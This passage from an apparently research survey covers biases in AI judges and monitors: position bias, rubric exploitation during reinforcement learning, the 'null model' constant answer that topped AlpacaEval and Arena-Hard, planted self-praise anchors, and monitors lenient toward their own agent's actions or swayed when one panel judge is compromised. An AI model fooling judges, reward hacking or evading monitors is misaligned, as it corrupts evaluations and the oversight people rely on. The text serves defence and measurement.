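A response that wins in both orders gets 1, one that wins only in the favoured slot gets ½, and one that loses in both gets 0. When the researchers train on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers instead, they keep only the pairs with the same winner in both orders.

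They also shuffled the order while training Rubric-ARM, and credit this with reducing its position bias. The comparison with RRM-7B doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, because the two judges differ in many other ways. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that learned only by imitating examples, already had an average gap of 2.47 points. Shuffling may have helped reduce the gap to 1.27 in Rubric-ARM, but measuring how much it helped would require a version of Rubric-ARM trained without it.

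*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the judge for agreeing with labels built from its own verdicts. The judge assesses each pair eight times during a training round, and the method combines the average verdict with the labels from earlier rounds to make the new label. A small extra reward goes to critiques that resemble the judge's other critiques. The method needs no human labels and doesn't directly reward agreement between the two orders. A judge that always chose the first slot would agree with itself perfectly, so there is no obvious reason for this reward to remove position bias.

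The training still reduced the bias. Averaged over two benchmarks, the share of pairs that Qwen3-4B judged correctly in both orders rose from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning with human labels. On one of the benchmarks, RewardBench, its ordinary accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the share judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.5, so much of the improvement seems to come from greater consistency.

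Human labels may still be worth their cost. J1-Llama-8B, a judge trained by reinforcement learning with labelled data, judged 42.0% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.4% after training with ConsistRM. Random guessing in each order would score 25%.

### Making unsupported claims less rewarding

When the imitation version's responses were regraded, nearly all of the drop in the average score came from the judge's new instructions. Removing credit when a quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer lowered the average by another 0.02 points, from 0.42 to 0.40. So the judge could recognize most of the unsupported claims once it was instructed to look for them. But this check was applied only to finished responses. A model trained against it might learn to include short passages that are easy to quote but explain little.

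A stronger judge leaves fewer errors to exploit. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was still improving at the last check, with a score of 0.316. But even a strong judge rewards only what the rubric covers. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. Training mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness, concision and relevance declined.

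The same researchers propose a way to decide when to stop training that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the difference reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop the runs with the weak judge.

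For reward models whose internal values are accessible, Fein and colleagues tested a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged the model's internal representations of hedged and confident answers, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and removed that direction from every new representation. If h is the representation and p is a direction of length 1, the corrected version is

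h′ = h − (p · h) × p

The method reduced the penalty for hedging from between 9 and 31 points to within 4 points of zero for all five models, while their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. It worked less well for position bias, where it reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's gap between the first and last options on mathematics questions only from 24 to 19 points. It also could not remove the models' tendency to agree with users' wrong answers without also weakening their agreement with correct ones.

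*Rubric Dropout* changes the reward instead of the judge. At each training step, it leaves out a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria, so the model can't rely on any one criterion. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded test answers every 20 steps without affecting training.

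Without dropout, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions peaked near step 200, then fell 21.5 points by step 600. Dropping half of the criteria limited the fall to 16.4 points and raised the average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4 to 57.4. On medical questions, dropout raised the average from 28.2 to 30.1. The best scores during training were about the same with and without dropout, so the method mainly slows the later decline.

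Randomly leaving out criteria gives less protection when some are near-duplicates, because the model can still earn the reward from any copy that remains. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria as a group, so the whole requirement is left out 50% of the time.

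Dropout doesn't remove order effects within a rubric, because the judge still scores every criterion before dropout discards some of the scores. It should also protect less against an answer that claims to meet the whole rubric than against a trick aimed at one criterion, because a judge that accepts the claim gives the answer credit on whichever criteria remain.

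## Benchmarks and leaderboards scored by AI judges

A benchmark combines a judge's verdicts into a score for each model, and a leaderboard ranks the models by score. A high rank is good publicity for a new model, so developers have a reason to care about biases that move a score by only a point or two.

### From one verdict to a rank

Comparing every pair of 22 models takes 231 comparisons for each prompt. Most benchmarks need fewer because they compare every model with the same baseline model. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) describes how this works in Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark with 500 difficult programming and mathematics prompts. The judge sees a candidate's answer next to one from the baseline, OpenAI's o3-mini, and gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It then judges the same pair in the opposite order. A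 strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. The candidate's score is its share of the wins, and models are ranked by score.

AlpacaEval 2.0 uses 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the software shows the judge each pair of answers once, in random order. The judge can't declare a tie. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the candidate's answer. A length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

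| Step | Who can move the result | How |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | The submitter | Style, or text aimed at the judge |
| Choosing the baseline | The benchmark's owner | A baseline far above or below the other models hides their differences |
| Assigning slots | The owner, or whoever runs the script | A default template favours one side |
| Choosing the judge and its instructions | The owner, or whoever runs the script | Another judge or output format shifts the scores |
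| Scoring inconsistent pairs | The owner | Ties and discarded pairs give different win rates |
| Publishing | The submitter | Reporting only the best of several runs |

Seemingly minor defaults can change a benchmark score. When Yorke had GPT-4.1 return only a verdict, without reasoning or several of the usual instructions, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts and the candidate, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 4.1 points lower. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge lowered the score by 4.0 points. Arena-Hard's documentation names Gemini 2.5 as the official judge but offers GPT-4.1 as an alternative, so two honest teams can publish scores that are not comparable.

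### The choice of baseline

A baseline can be too strong or too weak to separate the other models. Suppose four models answer a prompt. If the baseline beats all four, the results don't show which of them is better. If two beat the baseline and two lose to it, the results separate four of the six pairs.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* ("anchor" means the baseline model). They had five judges compare all pairs of 22 models on 750 Arena-Hard prompts, then checked how well each model would have worked as the baseline. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, the ranking reversed 5 of the 231 pairs relative to the full comparison. It reversed 21 when the baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, and 20 when it was Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest. On about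 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so two thirds of the comparisons with it did not help rank the others.

The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The best and worst of the five judges differed by 0.181 in their rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes. The best and worst of the 22 baselines differed by 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. This comparison slightly exaggerates the baseline's importance, because the gap between best and worst tends to be wider among 22 options than among five. The standard deviations are closer, at 0.057 across baselines for DeepSeek-V3 and about 0.07 across judges.

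By this measure, o3-mini was a good baseline for Arena-Hard v2.0, because it separated models on 61% of prompts, more than any other baseline, while o3 did so on 45%. But a good baseline becomes easy to beat as models improve. The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time, so later models could improve on GPT-4's score by less than five points. A benchmark's owner could also deliberately choose an extreme baseline to hide how far its own model trails the leaders.

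### How many prompts a ranking needs

Even a well-chosen baseline leaves many close pairs unresolved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs to detect a difference between two models with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level. If the better model does better on a share ½ + e of the prompts that separate the two, the number of separating prompts is roughly

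n = 1.55 / e²

For a 55–45 split, e is 0.05 and n is about 617. On average, only 45% to 61% of prompts separate two models, so the benchmark needs between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts in total. A test that also uses the strength of each preference needs about 930. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, including creative writing, and AlpacaEval has 805. Both are large enough for a 60–40 split, which requires at most 341 prompts because doubling the edge cuts the number needed to a quarter.

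Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found the same limit in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged ten models ten times on three benchmarks. Between four and six of the nine adjacent pairs on each leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable. Ayyagari attributes this to the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly repeatable judge would not fix it. Adding a second judge increased disagreement. Of 15 expected results between pairs of models, 12 held in every run with Gemini, but only 8 held with every judge that assessed them.

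Rerunning a benchmark can also change a model's rank when nothing else changes. Yorke ran Arena-Hard three times on one day with the same answers, the same version of GPT-4.1 as judge and a temperature of zero. The verdict (win, loss or tie) changed between runs on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these changes cancelled out, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. But several other models were within about two points, so it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. A developer who published only the second run would gain four places without changing the model.

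### Two models two points apart

Suppose model A would beat the baseline on 51% of 500 prompts, and model B on 49%, if the judge had no position bias. But the judge favours the first slot as strongly as the average model in Mazur's set (b = 0.588 in the model used earlier for candidate order). The table shows the expected scores.

| How often each model comes first | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
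| Both on every prompt | 65.2% | 63.4% |
| Both on no prompt | 36.6% | 34.8% |
| Both on 250 prompts | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| A on 230 prompts, B on 270 | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| A on no prompt, B on every prompt | 36.6% | 63.4% |

Applying the same fixed order to every model changes the scores by about 14 points but leaves A ahead. Treating the two models slightly differently is enough to change the ranking. B overtakes A once it comes first on 33 more prompts than A does.

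Someone could arrange this on purpose, but it can also happen when a developer tests a new model with one script and compares the result with published scores from another. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, two earlier evaluators did not randomize the order. If the software draws the slots at random for each model, an imbalance large enough to reverse A and B arises only about 2% of the time. Random variation in the verdicts is a bigger problem. If each verdict is a random draw with the probabilities in this example, B finishes ahead in about 27% of runs even when both models are shown first exactly half the time.

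Published gaps can be much smaller than two points. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists scores of 0.716, 0.715 and 0.714 for the models in third, fourth and fifth place on the original Arena-Hard. The benchmark has 500 prompts, so the gap between third and fifth equals the result of one prompt.

### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

In the best-known attack on these benchmarks, Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a "null model", a program that returned the same uninformative text for every prompt (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, October 2024). It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified model had 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, about level with the leader, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified score was 8.96.

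The text worked partly by exploiting the judge's tendency to prefer the first of two answers that seem equally good. Swapping the order did not stop it, because the researchers had designed it to win from either position. Randomizing the order or averaging over both orders protects against a candidate that benefits from being in one position, but not against one designed to exploit the judge's bias from both.

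Constant responses that only asserted their own quality won less than 1% of the time. In the training experiments, a judge did give full marks to responses that made unsupported claims of completeness, but those responses also discussed the question, and the judge had no better answer to compare them with.

Other safeguards did not stop the attack either. The researchers developed the text without access to the benchmark's instructions, so keeping those instructions secret would not have helped. The correction for length raised the win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short. In a test with Llama-3-8B as the judge, the researchers saw only paraphrases of the judge's prompt but still reached a 92.1% win rate with the original. A filter for unusual text missed some versions of the attack.

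### What changed, and whether later judges resist

In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024), one of the researchers, posting as xszheng2020, asked the benchmark's maintainers to list the result. A maintainer agreed to list it if the entry's name included the word "adversarial", and added it on October 23, 2024. Readers can tell from the name that this entry is adversarial, but no one in the discussion mentions changing the judge or its prompt to prevent similar entries.

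Arena-Hard changed more, with new prompts, a new baseline and newer judges in version 2.0. None of the later experiments described here repeats the null-model attack against the newer judges, so we can't assume the upgrade fixed the problem.

Tests of identical answers give some reason for optimism. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, showed judges two copies of the same answer and allowed them to declare a tie. Qwen3.6-35B and a served version of Qwen3.8 declared a tie on all 102 pairs under each of two sets of instructions. gpt-oss-120b picked a winner twice under one of the sets. But a judge may behave differently when both answers are blank. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts but picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two blank answers.

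Allowing ties therefore removes one opportunity for manipulation, at least with the newer judges. AlpacaEval's software already gives each side half a win when the two texts are identical, but this doesn't help when different texts seem equivalent to the judge.

Replacing GPT-4 with a newer judge is not enough by itself to prevent manipulation. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted answers with no content as correct in up to 35% of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet was also vulnerable. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports successful attacks on a commercial evaluation platform from Alibaba and finds that resistance varies considerably with the prompt template. These experiments used different attacks and tasks, so their rates don't predict how a null model would perform today.

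### A fixed order in ordinary practice

Careful developers also leave the order of candidates untested. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples. The system generates up to 29 candidate solutions and puts them all into one prompt. GPT-5.2 is run on this prompt three times, and each time it picks the two solutions it judges best. The first choice earns two points and the second earns one, and the two solutions with the most points become the system's final answers.

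The candidates appeared in the same order in all three runs. Land discloses this, acknowledges that it could favour some candidates, and suggests shuffling them. Combining the runs can't remove any position bias, because all three share it. Using a different order in each run would have taken almost no extra effort. Land was careful elsewhere, comparing nine ways of writing the puzzle grids as text.

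The judge is part of the contestant's own system, and the benchmark checks the final answers against known solutions, so this example involves neither cheating nor a biased benchmark. If the judge favoured the wrong candidate because of its position, the system lost points. The system still scored 72.9%, the highest verified result when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026. If an AI judge scored the benchmark, the same oversight would affect the score, and there would be no answer key to reveal it.

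### Demonstrated weaknesses and documented cheating

The null model shows that someone could cheat, but its creators announced what they had done. Most of the evidence that developers have actually manipulated leaderboards comes from benchmarks without AI judges.

The most detailed evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete there, analysed 2 million comparisons of 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the site had given selected developers an unfair advantage by letting them test many versions privately and withdraw results. The site changed its policies in April 2025 after a dispute over Meta's Llama 4 submission. Both cases involve selective testing or submission, which would work just as well with an AI judge.

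Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, points out that OpenAI reported a much higher score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than an outside researcher obtained. Reiter considers this gaming, but allows that OpenAI's changes to the test setup might be justified.

The evidence that AI-judged leaderboards have been distorted concerns length and style. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) explains that the original benchmark randomized the order of answers but left the judge's length and style biases uncorrected, because human raters shared them. Its use as a leaderboard then showed that models could gain a lot from these biases. Such gains don't prove that developers exploited the biases on purpose, since ordinary training can also make answers longer.

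None of these cases shows a developer gaining a leaderboard place through slot assignment or a planted anchor. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a favourable slot can't be detected from the answers and few benchmarks publish enough information to reveal it.

### What a benchmark should publish

A benchmark should state whether it judged each pair in one fixed order, in a random order, or in both orders. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer 72% of the time, and it also recommends reporting the number of randomized trials. If the order was random, it helps to report how often each model's answer came first, because an average over the whole leaderboard can hide an imbalance between two models ranked next to each other.

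A leaderboard should also publish the judge's flip rate on the leaderboard's own prompts and the direction of the flips. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes a reporting standard that includes position sensitivity. Repeating a test in the same order does not measure position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, found two judges in commercial use that were highly repeatable (above 0.95) but had a severe position bias. Repeats in the same order are still needed to measure noise, and Ayyagari recommends at least five.

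How a benchmark treats inconsistent pairs can by itself decide a ranking. The table shows two invented models, each judged in both orders on 500 prompts.

| Model | Wins both | Loses both | Inconsistent | Win rate if inconsistent pairs count as ties | Win rate if they are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 300 | 60 | 140 | 74.0% | 83.3% |
| Y | 345 | 95 | 60 | 75.0% | 78.4% |

Y leads under the first rule and X under the second, because dropping the inconsistent pairs favors X, which has many of them. Benchmarks also need a rule for partial disagreements, such as a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other. Yorke's main analysis counted these as wins. Counting them as ties reduced the share of outcomes that changed between identical runs from 21.2% to 19.3%.

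Usami and colleagues define a judge by its exact model version, chat template, rubric, and sampling settings, along with the program that extracts the verdict and the system that runs the model. Under this definition, changing any of these creates a new judge, even if the model's name stays the same. Providers also withdraw old versions. Ayyagari had to abandon one comparison because an older Gemini model became unavailable on the platform during the study.

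For this reason, a benchmark should release every verdict along with the slot each answer was in. Readers could then calculate the flip rate, apply a different rule to inconsistent pairs and check whether the slots were balanced, even after the judge is no longer available. This adds little cost because the benchmark has already paid for the verdicts. Yorke published the raw output of every run, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues released about 900,000 judgments.

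## Countermeasures and what they cost

Outsiders can find a bias in published verdicts, but the evaluator still has to keep it out of the result. No single remedy works against every bias, because each one removes only the influence it balances or leaves out.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging repeated calls | Random variation | Any bias the calls share | One call per repeat |
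| Random order | The average advantage of a slot over many comparisons | The luck of the slot in a single comparison | Almost nothing |
| Order averaging | The advantage of a slot in each comparison | Cues inside the candidates' texts | Two calls per pair, or more for a list |
| Context isolation | Earlier items and verdicts | Cues in the item itself | Repeated instructions, no shared reference point |
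| A list of permitted metadata | Prior scores, labels and endorsements | Claims inside the text | Any useful information in the dropped fields |
| A separate monitor | Signs that the action is the monitor's own | Whatever the actions themselves suggest | Another call, less context |
| An independent panel | Errors that the judges don't share | Errors that they do share | One call per judge |

Other remedies, such as PINE and consistency training, change the model itself, so an evaluator using a closed commercial judge can't apply them.

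### Averaging over both orders

Let f(x, y) be the probability that answer x wins when the judge sees x first and y second, with a tie counting as half a win. When y comes first, y wins with probability f(y, x), so x wins with probability 1 − f(y, x). Order averaging gives x the mean of its chances in the two slots:

g(x, y) = ½ × [f(x, y) + 1 − f(y, x)]

Exchanging the names gives the result for y:

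g(y, x) = ½ × [f(y, x) + 1 − f(x, y)]

Averaging a judge's results over both orders gives the two answers scores that always add up to 1, however biased the judge is. Two identical answers get ½ each. Suppose answer x beats answer y 70% of the time in the first slot and 40% in the second. Then x's average is 55% and y's is 45%, and swapping their order in the prompt changes neither figure.

Under the formula, both answers appear in the same slots, but they may not benefit equally from them. Suppose x and y are equally good, and the first slot is worth 1.0 to x but 0.2 to y in the logistic model used earlier. Then x wins with probability σ(1.0) = 73% in the first slot and 1 − σ(0.2) = 45% in the second, for an average of 59%. A text written to exploit the favoured slot could therefore keep some of its advantage.

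For a list of k candidates, the evaluator can judge the list k times, moving the first candidate to the end between calls, so that every candidate occupies every slot once. If each slot adds a fixed bonus to a score, every candidate receives the same bonuses overall, and they cancel when the candidates are compared. With ten candidates this takes 10 calls, compared with 90 for judging all 45 pairs in both orders.

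Rotating a list puts every candidate in each slot once, but it doesn't balance which candidate comes directly after which. In the four rotations of ABCD, B comes directly after A three times, and A never comes directly after B. If A is weak and a weak answer makes the next one look better, B benefits in those three lists. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB also use four lists and fill each slot evenly, and every candidate directly follows each rival once.

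Long lists are still hard to balance. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o ranked the six answers to each MT-Bench question. It matched human preferences on 86.8% of pairs when it wrote the ranking directly and on 83.7% when it compared the answers in pairs first, but the direct ranking had the most position bias. When the order of score options in a rubric was varied, three to five orders gave most of the benefit.

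### Random order, ties and averaged probabilities

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and the extra calls could have been used on new prompts. Suppose a judge picks the same winner in both orders on 70% of pairs, and a candidate wins half of those pairs. The table shows the standard error of the candidate's win rate under three plans.

| Plan | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
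| 400 pairs, random order | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 400 pairs, both orders | 800 | 2.1 points |
| 800 pairs, random order | 800 | 1.8 points |

If new prompts are available, 800 calls give a better estimate of the overall win rate when each prompt is judged once, with the answers in random order, than when half as many prompts are judged in both orders. A decision about one particular pair still needs both orders.

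A common rule calls a pair a tie when the two orders give different winners. If the judge reports only winners, this is the same as order averaging, since one win and one loss average to a half. If the judge also reports probabilities, the rule discards information. Suppose the judge gives x a 90% chance when x comes first and a 40% chance when y comes first. The rule declares a tie because the verdicts differ, but x's average probability is 65%, so x should win.

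Wang, Zhang and Choi tested both methods with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, counting a tie as half right. On RewardBench, accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the two written verdicts and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking the most likely verdict. On MT-Bench, the figures were 57.5% and 78.1%. A judge that rarely contradicts itself would gain much less from averaging, because the methods differ only on pairs where the judge's two verdicts conflict.

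Naming a winner for every uncertain pair raised the mean squared error in the RewardBench test from 0.240 to 0.265, because the averaged verdict sometimes picked the wrong winner where the older rule would have given a tie. Reporting the average preference as a number instead kept accuracy at 73.2% and lowered the error to 0.222. This requires an interface that reveals token probabilities, or enough repeated calls to estimate them.

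### Nine strategies on five judges

Soumik compared nine ways of prompting and combining judges, including a plain baseline. The table shows agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and accuracy on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. "Both orders" refers to the tie rule, and "Combined" adds a five-part rubric and step-by-step reasoning to that rule.

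| Judge | MT-Bench, baseline | MT-Bench, both orders | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, baseline | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 53.5% |
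| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method produced the highest agreement on MT-Bench, at about $0.001 per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about 15 times the price. Both judges' gains from the combined method are clearly significant after correcting for the 20 comparisons, but no strategy measurably improved Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

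Soumik advises against swapping on material like LLMBar, where it lowered every judge's accuracy, but the scoring makes a drop almost inevitable. LLMBar has no ties among its correct answers, so a tie always counts as an error, and under the tie rule a judge gets credit only for pairs it gets right in both orders. GPT-4o's fall from 73.4% to 62.3% means about 11 points of its baseline score depended on the order, so the baseline overstated its accuracy. On MT-Bench, extra ties were often correct, because people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties and most judges had declared fewer than 20. An evaluator who knows that one answer must be better should average the probabilities instead of declaring ties.

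Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0% when it saw the answers in only one order. But reasoning isn't a safe default, since Wang, Zhang and Choi found that judges scoring answers did better without it in 30 of 40 cases when the final score was an average weighted by the judge's probability for each score. Reasoning also did not protect GPT-4.1 from the influence of prior scores.

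Style bias was far larger than position bias in Soumik's tests. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. The bias score, the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias was at most 0.04. Two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

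The position test used identical answers and allowed ties, which hides most position bias, so the comparison between the two biases is uneven. The style bias is still large enough to justify giving all candidates the same formatting before judging them. This can make technical answers harder to use if it removes headings and code blocks. Technical answers are also where most of the judges showed their strongest preference for Markdown.

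### Cues that move with the text

Judging both orders changed the style bias by no more than 0.06. It also doesn't remove the effect of an anchor inside a candidate's text, because style and anchor both move with the text when the order changes. Let d be the candidate's advantage in quality, b the bonus for the first slot, and a the bonus from a statement in which the candidate praises its own work. The candidate's margin is d + a + b in the first slot and d + a − b in the second, so averaging the two cancels b and leaves d + a. Randomizing the order doesn't remove a either.

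*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) lists apologies, appeals to authority, length and position among the features that sway safety judges without making an answer safer. Swapping the order of the answers can balance only position, because changing any of the others means changing the answer itself.

To reduce anchoring, a separate program can remove an answer's statements about its own quality before the judge reads it, but it may also delete an honest warning that a result is uncertain. Requiring the judge to support its assessment of each criterion with a quotation keeps the text intact and removes credit for unsupported claims, but makes judgments longer.

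### One item, one conversation

Context isolation means judging each item in a fresh conversation that contains only the item and the criteria, so earlier verdicts can't affect the result.

Judging each item in a fresh conversation isn't always the more expensive option. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each of 20 items takes 500. Fresh conversations use 30,000 input tokens, almost three times the 11,000 used by one prompt with all 20 items. But a single conversation in which the judge receives the items one at a time and rereads everything before each verdict uses 125,000, even without counting its replies. Providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed, which narrows the cost gap between that conversation and the fresh ones.

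Judges may also need to assess each criterion separately. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked judges whether a response broke a rule, first showing them only that rule and then a larger set that included it. One response encouraged a user to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that it violated the rule against regulated advice when shown only that rule, but found no violation when the rule was part of a longer document. In nearly all such inconsistencies, the judge was more lenient with the larger set, and the inconsistencies became more common as the set grew. Further training and clearer rules helped, but prompts for structured reasoning didn't reliably help.

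These inconsistencies show that an author could weaken the enforcement of a document's existing rules by adding harmless ones. They don't prove that checking each rule alone is better, because a stricter verdict isn't necessarily more accurate. Checking 50 rules separately also takes 50 calls per response, so an evaluator might reserve separate checks for the most important rules.

Batching is worth keeping when the evaluator needs fine distinctions within a group, because the judge can compare each item with the others. Each batch should then contain a random mix of items, and every item should appear in several batches. Batching is poorly suited to a fixed pass mark, because the judge's standard can shift with the other items in the batch.

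### Which metadata the judge may see

An evaluator can keep anchors out of the metadata by listing the permitted fields, such as the task, the answer and the language, and having the program that builds the prompt drop everything else. A list of forbidden fields is weaker, because a new field gets through until someone adds it to the list. Dropping a field is also safer than replacing its value with "unknown", since even uninformative notes about a text's source have shifted verdicts.

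A prior score for the same version of the work is still worth keeping outside the prompt, and the evaluator can combine it with the judge's own score afterwards. For a revised draft, the judge may need the list of faults the author was supposed to fix, but not the old grade.

### Keeping the monitor apart from the agent

When a monitor needs an agent's history, the system should present it in a new conversation, as material from someone else, and without the agent's own commentary where possible. This avoids the format in which monitors were too lenient towards their own actions, but it requires extra processing and can cause false alarms when the omitted commentary contained a legitimate reason for an action.

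If the agent can appeal against a verdict, a new monitor should receive the action and the objection together, without the earlier verdict.

A developer who moves to a different monitor model has to set the alarm threshold again. The safety lab Apollo Research (2026) tested judges on 2,904 records of coding agents at work, with failures that the researchers had inserted. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give higher severity scores than Claude Sonnet and Opus. If a new monitor's scores run one point lower and the threshold stays at 6, actions that the old monitor would have scored between 6 and 7 no longer trigger the alarm.

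### Panels of independent judges

Apollo Research also found that averaging different models, which may have different biases, worked better than sampling one model repeatedly.

The rule for combining verdicts determines how easily someone can manipulate the panel. Suppose three judges each catch 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The last column is for the case where an attacker can make one judge approve everything.

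| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught with one judge compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three flag it | 72.9% | 0.01% | 0% |
| At least two flag it | 97.2% | 0.7% | 81% |
| At least one flags it | 99.9% | 14.3% | 99% |

Requiring a unanimous vote to flag an item nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets an attacker succeed by swaying a single judge. The rule suits a service whose main problem is false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes one at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its evaluators had flagged so many acceptable messages that only 0.6% of flags were correct. The team began failing an item only when repeated runs of a judge all failed it, chose a judge model for each evaluator, and softened the rubrics. Confirmed false flags fell by 99%, the share of flags that were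 correct rose to 49%, and all 21 evaluators still caught every case in a test set of egregious failures. Because the team made the three changes together, the contribution of unanimity is unknown. The test also doesn't show whether the system still catches subtle failures.

Real judges share errors, which makes a panel less useful than its size suggests. If m judges have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

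m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no panel can be worth more than two. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. Agreement alone isn't a fault, since accurate judges also agree. The clearest evidence of redundancy is that two judges make the same mistakes on items with known answers.

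Judges can also discuss a case if each records its own verdict first. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested this with three small models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model rated a case alone, joined a chat of up to ten rounds to seek agreement, and then rated the case again in private. The cases included 50 records of agents at work, and in half of these the agent had a hidden malicious goal.

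Discussion made the ratings of the malicious records more accurate than a simple average of the three initial ratings, improving the collective result on 19 of the 25 records. It caused no alarms on the harmless records, whose highest average suspicion after discussion was 2.8 out of 10. Discussion did not help groups of three copies of the same model in the two tasks where the researchers tested this, counting objects in a jar and reviewing scientific papers.

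After the discussion, 417 of 447 private ratings of the malicious records repeated the group's answer. The three judges' later ratings therefore hardly count as separate evidence, and an evaluator who saves only those can't see who disagreed beforehand. Nobody in these experiments tried to manipulate a judge. If a planted anchor moved one judge's score from 4 to 9 while the others gave 3 and 4, the median of the independent scores would stay at 4, but in a discussion the affected judge could persuade the others. Independent verdicts should therefore decide security-critical cases, with discussion reserved for cases where the judges disagree and a person will look at the result.

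### Telling a judge not to be biased

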